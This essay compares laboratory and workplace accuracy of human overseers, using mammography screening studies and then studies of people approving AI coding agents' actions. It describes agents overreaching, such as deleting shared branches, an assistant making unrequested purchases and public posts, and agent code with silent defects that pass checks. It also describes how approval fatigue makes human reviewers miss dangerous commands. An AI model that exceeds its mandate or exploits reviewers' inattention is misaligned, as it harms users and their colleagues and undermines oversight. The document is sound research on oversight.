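No study has yet measured the same people judging AI debates both in an experiment and at work. Researchers have made this kind of comparison with people who read mammograms, the X-rays that screening programs use to look for breast cancer in women without symptoms. The reader, usually a radiologist, decides whether to recall a woman for further tests. This work resembles overseeing a reliable AI system in that nearly every case is harmless, the signs of trouble are often ambiguous, and a reader who misses something may not find out for years.

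Two numbers describe a reader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall. A reader who becomes more suspicious recalls more women from both groups, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

### The same readers in both settings

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "Laboratory" Effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. Cancer was more common in the mixture than in ordinary screening. On average, the radiologists made better decisions in the clinic than in the laboratory (*P* = 0.035) and differed less from one another (*P* < 0.01). If the same is true of AI oversight, experiments with paid judges underestimate how accurate overseers are and exaggerate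 the differences between them.

Accountability is one possible reason, since radiologists have to answer for their mistakes at work. But the radiologists in this experiment also had computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas, in the clinic but not in the laboratory, according to Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) in *Screening Mammography*.

Soh and colleagues compared the two settings while keeping the information the same. Ten expert readers in Australia each reread 200 examinations that they had reported over the previous five years. The researchers measured how well a reader's old and new decisions agreed with a statistic called Kendall's *W*. For two sets of decisions,

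*W* = (1 + *r*) / 2

where *r* is the rank correlation between them. Unrelated decisions therefore give a *W* of 0.5, and identical ones give 1.

| Decisions compared | *W* | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Original report and rereading in the reader's own clinic | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Original report and rereading in a laboratory | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Original report and rereading in a laboratory, without the woman's earlier mammograms | 0.69 | 0.38 |
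| Two readings in identical laboratory conditions, by five other experts | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Experts often disagreed with their own earlier decisions even under the same conditions, and moving from clinical work to a test reduced agreement only a little further. The room made no visible difference, and *Radiologist Self-training* similarly found no significant overall difference between Australian radiologists who took a test at a conference workshop and those who took it at work. Missing information seems to matter more, which is a reason for caution about debate experiments that hide the source text or forbid judges to look anything up.

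Readers in Soh and colleagues' tests also tended to find more cancers than they had in the clinic, the opposite of what Gur and colleagues' result would suggest. The difference was not statistically significant, and the choice of cases could have produced it. The researchers aimed to give each reader ten cancers the reader had found in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, so clinical sensitivity was about 50% by design. If a reader had a 70% chance of spotting any of these cancers on any given day, the reader would find 70% of each group on rereading, and sensitivity would appear to rise by 20 points although the reader was no better. The five other experts, who read one of these sets, had a median sensitivity of 70%. A set made up mostly of cancers found in the clinic would make readers appear to do worse in the test.

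### Do test scores identify good readers?

An organization might use a test to choose its overseers, as Khan and colleagues did to choose their debate judges. For the test to be useful, people who do well on it should also do well at work, but it doesn't have to predict anyone's exact accuracy.

In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance in Clinical Practice*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) compared 83 American radiologists' test scores with their records at work. Each radiologist read one of four test sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them read a fifth set two years later. The researchers used a correlation that is 1 if the test scores and work records rank the radiologists identically and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

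On sets with only 15 cancers, many of them hard to detect, the correlation was 0.46 for sensitivity and 0.24 for specificity when the right answer was an expert panel's view of whom to recall. On sets with 30 cancers, the correlations were close to zero. Across all sets, they were 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, and neither was statistically significant.

Chance must have weakened these correlations. With 15 cancers in a test, two equally good readers could easily find 11 and 13 of them, scoring 73% and 87%. The clinical records also contained few cancers, an average of only 26 per radiologist in the three years before the first test. Chance of this sort doesn't explain why the sets with more cancers did worse, but that result is also very uncertain, because only 26 radiologists had usable sensitivity figures for those sets. Miglioretti and colleagues add that obvious cancers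 do little to distinguish good readers from mediocre ones.

A much larger comparison was more encouraging. Chen, James and Jenkins (2020), in *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test*, compared test scores with work records for 452 readers in England's national screening program. Readers who found more cancers in the test also tended to find more at work. Those with unusually poor test scores found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, while the others found 7.9. Chen and colleagues conclude that such a test could identify people who perform poorly at work, although the difference was only seven cancers per 10,000 women.

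In Miglioretti and colleagues' study, a difference between cases could also easily be mistaken for a difference between settings. The radiologists' average sensitivity was 87% at work and 69% on the tests, and their average specificity was 91% at work and 74% on the tests. The test mammograms were harder than everyday ones, which could make the radiologists seem careless when no patient was involved. The researchers could compare the two settings on the same mammograms because they also had the original clinical decisions, mostly by other radiologists. When decisions were judged by who actually had cancer, sensitivity was almost the same in both settings (72% to 83% on the tests, 73% to 83% in the clinic), and specificity was higher on the tests (62% to 69%, compared with 47% to 62%).

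An experiment on AI oversight could mislead in the same way. If judges are right 75% of the time on difficult questions chosen by researchers, and overseers judge 95% of everyday outputs correctly, the overseers are not necessarily better, because they might do just as badly on the difficult questions.

### When bad cases are rare

As in the screening-test question put to the Nairobi students, prevalence changes the meaning of a verdict even if the person giving it behaves in exactly the same way. Consider a reader who flags 88% of bad cases and 12% of good ones. If *p* is the prevalence, the share of flags that are right is

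0.88 *p* / (0.88 *p* + 0.12 (1 − *p*))

| Out of 10,000 cases | Half are bad | One in a hundred is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases flagged | 4,400 of 5,000 | 88 of 100 |
| Good cases flagged | 600 of 5,000 | 1,188 of 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 88% | 6.9% |

If nearly nine in ten of a reader's flags are correct in a typical experiment, more than nine in ten will be wrong when bad cases are rare, even if the reader is just as skilled. If 1% of cases are bad, a reader who catches 88% of them can flag no more than about 0.9% of good cases if half of the flags are to be right.

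Screening programs cope partly by recalling few women. Health Imaging reported that in a randomized trial at 46 English screening centers, readers recalled about 4.1% of women and found cancer in about 0.9%, so roughly one in five recalled women had cancer. They recalled only about 3% of the women without cancer, compared with 12% in the example. But readers who are less willing to recall women also tend to miss more cancers.

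*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared radiologists' performance at work and in the laboratory at a hospital in Boston. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms under invented patient names, half of them with cancer, into the routine work of 14 radiologists. Because the extra cases arrived so slowly, cancer remained rare, at about 1% of the total. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on one, the system revealed that it was a test. Nine months after the last test case, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

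The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during routine work and 12% in the laboratory. They recalled fewer of the healthy cases during routine work (20%, compared with 27%), though that difference could be due to chance. Of the 15 cancers missed at work, seven were found by all six laboratory readers and each of the other eight by at least one, so the signs were visible in every case.

Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses mainly to low prevalence. When people rarely find anything, they demand stronger evidence before reporting something, and they stop searching sooner. Greater caution alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The standard model of detection assumes that the evidence in healthy and cancerous cases follows two overlapping bell curves. Under that model, a reader with the laboratory scores who became cautious enough to flag 20% of healthy cases instead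 of 27% would miss about 17% of cancers. The remaining 13 percentage points could come from shorter searches or something else about routine work. They could also be partly due to chance, since only one radiologist read each of the 50 cancers at work.

The setting changed along with the prevalence, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A fully controlled version would be impossible, because radiologists who found cancer in half their patients would notice at once that something was wrong. Evans and colleagues think poor motivation is an unlikely explanation, since the readers missed more cancers when they believed the patients were real.

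### Why the two experiments disagree

Gur and colleagues found that radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory, while Evans and colleagues found that they missed more cancers in the clinic. Prevalence can't explain the disagreement, because cancer was rare in both clinics and common in both laboratory sessions. The studies still disagree when missed cancers and false alarms count equally. By that measure, the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study were right on 75% of the 100 cases at work and about 80% in the laboratory.

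A more likely explanation is that Gur and colleagues' radiologists had software in the clinic that they lacked in the laboratory, whereas Evans and colleagues' radiologists read the same electronic files both times. The cases also differed, because Evans and colleagues deliberately included some cancers that an earlier reader had missed. Those are probably the cancers that a reader expecting to find nothing would miss again. Evans and colleagues' experiment is the better guide to how many serious problems an overseer will miss, because the readers had the same material in both settings and didn't know that anyone was testing them at work.

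Readers also behave differently when a false alarm has no consequences. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019) gave five radiologists 200 mammograms, 20 of them with cancer, and let them recall as many women as they liked. The radiologists recalled between 18.5% and 34%, although Australian guidelines suggest 10% for a first screening. The researchers suggest that the radiologists knew nobody would really be called back, and may have expected many cancers in an experiment.

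When software limited the same radiologists to 20 recalls, their median sensitivity fell from 80% to 55% and their median specificity rose from 81% to 95%. The limit was severe, since a reader could find all 20 cancers only if every recall was correct. But it also made the readers much more alike, narrowing the range of specificity from 72–88% when they could choose freely to 93–95%. Shared rules like this could be one reason Gur and colleagues found less variation in the clinic.

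Most debate experiments cannot show this effect, because a judge who has to choose between two answers gains nothing from being generally suspicious or trusting. An overseer who decides whether to accept a single output has to choose how suspicious to be, and that choice will depend on how often problems occur and how much harm a false alarm does. Consultancy judges face the same choice, but their adviser is wrong far more often.

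Both problems have partial remedies. In Miglioretti and colleagues' study, the test sets with fewer cancers best predicted radiologists' work, though about 14% of the cases in those sets were still cancers, compared with well under 1% in practice. Evans and colleagues suggest routinely including hidden test cases in quality checks. An organization that oversees an AI system could do the same with known bad outputs, which would let it measure its overseers' performance at work instead of predicting it from an experiment.

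### Fatigue over long sessions

Laboratory research has long suggested that people miss more as a monotonous task goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, trace the idea to radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes and fewer aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 publications on the subject but only four earlier studies of people doing their real work.

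Experiments with medical images have found similar declines. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalyzed six laboratory studies in which doctors and other trained readers looked for tumors, fractures and similar problems. Sensitivity fell or specificity rose in the three studies with the longest sessions. The largest change was in a study of 100 chest scans, where sensitivity fell by 41 percentage points from beginning to end. The researchers found no such decline in shorter sessions with 27 or about 50 mammograms.

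The English trial tested whether this happens in real screening. Two readers normally examine each woman's mammograms, often going through a batch in the same order, so if attention fades, both are at their worst on the same women. In the trial, one group of reader pairs went through each batch in opposite orders, so that their attention would be lowest on different women. If vigilance was declining, this should have caught more cancers. But according to Health Imaging, the readers found cancer in 0.87% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.88% when they used the same order, with about 600,000 women in each group.

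Most batches were short, so a decline might have appeared only later. A 2024 study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the trial's records to follow 360 readers through as many as 200 examinations without a break of 20 minutes or more. Cancer detection did not fall significantly. The readers sped up, from about 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they recalled fell from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% at the 200th examination. Most of the recalls they avoided would have been false alarms, so their overall accuracy improved.

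A similar study in Norway did find a small loss, with the rate at which readers found cancer falling by about 5% over the first 100 examinations. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe this as a contrast to their own result, but the two estimates are close. The English estimate, projected over the same number of examinations, is a fall of about 4%, with a margin of error from an 11% fall to a 2% rise, so a loss of the Norwegian size could exist in England too. Such a loss would still be far smaller than the drop in the chest scan experiment.

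Mammogram readers have several advantages over Mackworth's observers. The image stays on the screen until they decide, they choose when to take a break, and they probably care about the patients. In the chest scan experiment, the images scrolled past at a fixed speed, which may help explain why performance fell so far.

These advantages don't rule out fatigue over a whole working day. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 10 trainee radiologists on long shifts that found major discrepancies in 2% of reports from the last two hours and 1% of earlier ones. It also describes an analysis of more than 2.9 million examinations that linked major discrepancies to longer shifts and heavier workloads. Doctors may receive different kinds of cases late in a shift, so part of the increase might have another cause. The effect may also depend on experience, according to RSNA's *Radiologist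 Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs*.

The debate experiments provide little evidence about fatigue, because their judges never worked long shifts. A programmer who reviews an AI system's code at their own pace may maintain their performance as well as the mammogram readers did. Someone whose AI agent keeps interrupting with requests has much less control over the pace and could develop approval fatigue even while wide awake.

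### When a helpful tool stops helping

The mammogram studies so far mostly concern the level of accuracy, but experiments on computer-aided detection compared reading with and without a tool, which is closer to how researchers compare debate with consultancy. Early results were promising. In *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography* (2000), Warren Burhenne and colleagues found that the software marked 77% of a group of cancers that were visible enough to justify a recall but that radiologists had missed.

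Computer-aided detection software had disappointing results in clinical practice. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covered about 429,000 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the number of biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could have been due to chance. Overall accuracy was lower with the software than without it.

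Radiologists might have needed time to get used to the software, and the software might have improved later. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) looked at newer digital mammograms in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Among more than 600,000 examinations, sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost identical. Radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software found a smaller share of cancers when they used it. Neither study assigned the software at random, so facilities that used it may have differed in other ways, but the software didn't bring the improvement that the early research had suggested.

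One explanation is that cancer is much rarer in screening than in laboratory sets. Suppose the software marks every cancer and also puts one false mark on every examination. In a laboratory set of 1,000 examinations, half of them with cancer, readers see 500 correct marks and 1,000 false ones, so they have good reason to look carefully at each. In screening, with five cancers per 1,000 women, they see five correct marks and 1,000 false ones, so ignoring a mark is nearly always the right decision. Readers might also search unmarked areas less carefully, which is a form of automation bias.

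More recent AI systems have done much better. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening by two readers or to screening with AI. The AI system scored each examination for risk, sent most to one reader and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The rate of false alarms was almost the same, and the AI group required 44% less reading work.

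Finding more cancers at screening isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm, so it also matters how many cancers develop between screenings. In 2026, Gommers and colleagues published follow-up results from the same trial showing that slightly fewer women in the AI group developed such cancers (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). This was enough to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure.

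The Swedish system was more accurate than the older software, but it also had a different function. It sorted examinations by risk, which gave readers a small group in which cancer was much more common than usual and good reason to look closely at those cases. The older software interrupted the reading of ordinary cases with marks that were nearly always wrong. Both kinds of system looked useful in tests on selected mammograms, but those tests alone couldn't show which would help in practice.

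Debate could run into the same difficulty as the older software. In experiments, each debater is right half the time, so judges have reason to take both seriously. If an AI system's answers are right 99% of the time and a second system must always argue against them, 99% of the second system's objections will be wrong. Overseers who read hundreds of mistaken objections may stop taking them seriously and miss the rare correct one. An experiment in which half of the answers are wrong can't show how serious this problem is. Holding a debate only when there is some other sign of a problem might work better, much as the Swedish trial used a second reader only for the riskiest examinations.

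### Laboratory and field results in other research

Economists and psychologists have long argued about how often laboratory results hold elsewhere. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007), the economists Steven Levitt and John List described several features of experiments that could distort behavior. Participants know a researcher is watching, may think about how moral they look, and make decisions for small stakes without the task's usual context. The people who volunteer may also be unusual. List had earlier found that sports card dealers rewarded generous buyers in an experiment, but did so less in the marketplace when they were unlikely to meet the buyer again.

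Colin Camerer replied in *The Promise and Success of Lab–Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2015) that few studies had compared closely matched tasks in the laboratory and the field, and that most of those had found good agreement. He also reanalyzed the sports card data and considered the evidence of a difference weak. Like Kessler and Vesterlund, he thought experiments were meant to find general principles and so didn't have to imitate a particular workplace.

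Levitt and List's argument is strongest for behavior such as generosity, where people want to make a good impression. Observation probably affects debate judges differently, since it might make them read more carefully but doesn't help them tell which answer is right. The lack of context and how researchers recruit participants are more serious concerns for debate, because overseers have a different workload and see far fewer bad cases than paid judges do.

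The largest comparison, Gregory Mitchell's *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012), collected 217 pairs of laboratory and field results from 82 meta-analyses (studies that combine earlier findings) in psychology. Laboratory and field effects pointed in the same direction about six times out of seven, but agreement varied by subject. In industrial and organizational psychology, the study of people at work, the sizes of laboratory and field effects had a correlation of about 0.9, and very few effects changed direction. In social psychology, the correlation was only about 0.5, and roughly a quarter of the effects changed direction. Large laboratory effects were more likely to hold in the field than small or medium ones.

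A high correlation between laboratory and field effects doesn't mean that the effects are the same size. If every field effect were exactly half its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would be perfect, but anyone relying on the laboratory figures would expect twice the real benefit.

Effects measured in the laboratory are sometimes similar in size to those measured at work. *Peer Effects on Worker Output in the Laboratory Generalize to the Field* (Herbst and Mas, 2015) compared 11 laboratory studies and 23 field studies of whether people work harder alongside productive colleagues. On average, when a coworker's productivity rose by 10%, a person's productivity rose by about 1.2%. The difference between the laboratory and field averages was small enough to be due to chance, and results varied about as much across studies in both settings. However, the tasks in these experiments were simple,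 and nobody was trying to mislead the workers.

Debate belongs partly to each of Mitchell's two subjects, because judging is a work task but depends on how people respond to persuasion, which social psychologists study. Debate's ten-point lead in Khan and colleagues' experiment is also only a small-to-medium effect. It is about 0.4 in the standardized units that psychologists use, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The results that Mitchell compared came from meta-analyses, whereas only a handful of experiments have tested debate with human judges. The chance that debate would still have an advantage among real overseers could therefore be lower than six in seven, especially if nearly all of the AI system's answers were good.

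## How people supervise AI agents in tests and in daily use

The nearest equivalent to the mammogram studies in AI oversight concerns coding agents, which write software and often ask the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has measured how often paid testers refused a dangerous request, and also knows how often its customers refuse requests in their own work.

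An agent's requests for approval can be hard to judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete some of them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. To catch this, a person would have to notice where the branches were, remember the original instruction and consider who else might need the branches, whereas approving the command takes one click and lets the agent continue.

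### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment with paid testers. The company hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of a normal permission request. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

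Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This experiment is more realistic than most debate experiments in one respect. Each tester saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones and had no reason to expect it, whereas a debate judge knows that one of the two answers is wrong. Because the command was "clearly dangerous", testers might have done even worse with a subtle mistake like deleting the branches.

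However, Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless requests. If they refused 3% of those, they could at least partly tell dangerous commands from safe ones, but if they refused 13% of all requests, their refusals of the dangerous command were hardly better than chance.

Approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them after many harmless ones, probably explains part of the fall in refusals from 17% to 5%, but it's uncertain how much. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. Suppose that 17% of testers always notice a dangerous command and the rest never do. Careful people read slowly, so they might make up only 5% of those who get through 50 requests. Refusals would then fall from 17% to 5% even though nobody's attention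 had changed.

It is also unclear how much the testers knew about software. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", but its chart caption, as quoted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), calls them "paid developers". A professional tester may not recognize a destructive command that an experienced programmer would spot immediately.

### What Anthropic's customers approve

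Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many users approve reflexively. It had earlier reported a figure of 93%.

An approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous requests users catch, because most requests are harmless. Suppose two users each review 10,000 requests, 10 of which are dangerous. One refuses all 10, along with 290 harmless requests that don't suit the task. The other refuses 300 harmless requests and approves all 10 dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of requests. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or the product may have attracted different users.

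The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Checking a plan helps users get what they want, while checking a routine command mostly slows them down. Users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different one, so the 39% doesn't measure accuracy either. And people who review plans may be more careful than average. Even so, the gap between 39% and 3% suggests that how closely people look depends heavily on what an agent asks them to decide.

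Many users also arrange to see fewer requests. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that people still chose to see, and the least patient users are probably underrepresented in it.

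Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5% for people who had used it about 10 times.

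Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong. That may be right, but most interruptions have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, which Anthropic's own model classified, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A user who often interrupts to correct misunderstandings could still miss a command that deletes a colleague's work. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who has switched off approvals may not notice a harmful command until it has run.

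The comparison has other weaknesses, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the increase may come from people changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the beginning.

Some harmful actions get past real users. Anthropic re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, a model judged that 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live company database. This figure doesn't measure how often users catch harmful actions, because flagged sessions are unusual and Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous requests users refused.

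### Are people more careful with their own work?

The testers had nothing of their own at risk. If they assumed that a dangerous command couldn't hurt anyone in a test environment, they were right, and it was reasonable to approve it and get on with the task. A programmer whose own files are at risk has a much better reason to read the request. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Real users want the agent to finish, and may have seen thousands of harmless requests over several months. The 13.6% could therefore be too low or too high for real users.

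*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a follow-up survey of others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Both answers suggest that people are more lenient in a test environment than they would be in their jobs.

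However, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of being faster. These are self-reports, and people may overstate how careful they are. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, though the two groups are different.

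People with more at stake don't always report being more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, and 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving actions without close review more often than the others for six of the seven kinds.

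Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers weren't a representative sample, and those who know most about the risks may be more honest about their habits. Developers of safety-critical systems may also rely on later checks to catch mistakes. Still, the survey doesn't support the idea that responsibility alone makes people read requests.

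For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves. This advice makes sense only if people check much more carefully in those situations than Anthropic's testers did, and an experiment with nothing at stake can't show whether they do.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in an announcement that an automated check would replace most permission requests by default for many customers, and a low score for human reviewers helped to justify the change. That is a reason to want an independent replication, but even if real users were three times as likely as the testers to refuse a dangerous command, they would still approve about 59% of them. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, also accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't lead to safe behavior, although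 he offers no new measurements.

A study of real users could settle the question by adapting the method of Evans and colleagues, who hid test mammograms among real ones. Users would agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when to expect them. As they did their own work, the software would sometimes display a dangerous command in place of a harmless one. If they approved it, only the harmless one would run. The same users would also spend time in a test environment like the one Anthropic built.

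The researchers would need to time each test at random. To measure fatigue, they would compare early and late tests only among sessions long enough to include either. They would also record how often people refused ordinary requests, to distinguish good judgement from general suspicion. Even if different people worked in each setting, about 530 people per setting would give the study an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 13.6% to 20%. Ideally, researchers outside the company would run the study and commit to publishing the result whatever it was.

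### A simulated day with an assistant

Two independent experiments from 2026 tested people on different kinds of oversight. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people who didn't work in the software industry and analyzed the results of 113. Participants earned $10 for a task that took about 11 minutes, or roughly $55 an hour, more than the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates.

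The participants supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails and a trip to the airport. The assistant took 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, and the other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the user had asked for. These included buying travel insurance for $12, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was traveling.

Thirty-four participants had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions and 94.1% of the actions that the task required, so they could tell the two apart. Almost all of them approved one overreaching action, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Excluding that call, they approved about 32% of the overreaching actions.

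These participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of the dangerous commands. They had only 18 requests to read, all in plain language, and supervising the assistant was their entire task. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so they had good reason to stay alert. They compared each action with a short list of goals, which takes less expertise than recognizing a destructive command. But the money and messages were imaginary, and people might be more careful with their own.

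Another 35 participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreach. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who had to review every action, even though they saw fewer requests. Fewer requests therefore don't guarantee that people will consider each one more carefully.

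Part of this difference may come from who saw which requests, since people who had chosen "never" for a category weren't asked about it again. But participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests they received for actions they had said, before the simulation, that the assistant should never take. What people say they would allow may therefore be a poor guide to what they approve during a task, which is another reason to be cautious about the surveys of developers.

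### Code that looks correct

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how people check an agent's finished work, and began with interviews of 12 regular users of AI. They said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when a task seemed unimportant or when the system had been right several times in a row. Some did this deliberately, while others noticed only after something went wrong.

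The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it had an obvious fault that made an automatic check fail, and in the last two it had a silent defect, which violated one of the requirements but passed the check. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functionality.

In one task, for example, the code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds. The agent's version ignored refunds. The provided example wouldn't reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

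Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with available results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer would have learned very little about which code was faulty by asking them how sure they were.

In 65 of the 71 failures, participants did more than run the required check, but often they only reran the example or asked the agent to review its own work. They tested for a relevant problem in 40 cases and produced evidence of the actual defect in 35. In five of those, they didn't realize what the evidence meant.

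Effort still mattered. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked a high-stakes task more, which directly supports the objection that people in experiments hold back effort. But skill seemed to matter too. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A beginner with more at stake might spend longer on the code and still not think of testing a refund.

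People also improved when they learned about their mistakes. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could partly explain the improvement. An obvious failure may have a much shorter effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive. If it holds up, people using a mostly reliable agent would quickly lose the caution that its occasional failures produce.

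### Approving an action and judging a debate

A user who approves an agent's actions has a very different job from a debate judge:

| | Judging one of Khan and colleagues' debates | Approving a coding agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Deciding which answer is right | Getting the user's own work done |
| Choice | Two answers, one of them wrong | One action, almost always harmless |
| Arguments | Both sides, over three rounds | No opponent to argue against the action |
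| Evidence | Quotations from a story the judge can't open | The user's own files and original instruction |
| Easiest response | No answer is easier to give | Approve |
| Workload | 47 questions over four weeks | Often dozens or hundreds of requests a day |

A user has the advantage of knowing what they meant better than any outside judge, and whether an agent should delete old branches, for example, depends on this. But a debate judge has only the debate to think about, whereas *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that a user has to pursue a goal of their own while checking each step and anticipating its consequences.

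Because of these differences, the 13.6% figure is weak evidence that people would judge debates badly. Anthropic's testers saw a dangerous command with nobody arguing against it. In a debate, an opposing system could have pointed out which files the command would destroy. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* readily identified faults when a failed check pointed to them, and a good objection might direct a judge's attention in the same way.

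The debate results are just as weak a guide to how users approve agents' requests. Khan and colleagues' judges spent an average of at least nine minutes on each verdict. At that rate, a user would need at least seven and a half hours to review 50 requests.

Approving requests without reading them may be sensible for the user. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a request properly takes 20 seconds. The user would spend about five and a half hours reading for every dangerous command they found. If the damage would take them two hours to repair, they save time by not reading at all. If the command deletes branches that 10 colleagues need, reading is well worth it for the company, but the user bears only part of the loss.

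An agent that asked only about rare and important decisions would give its user more reason to read each request, as people already seem to do with plans. If it also gave a serious argument against the action, the user's job would be much closer to a debate judge's, and the debate experiments would better predict the user's performance.

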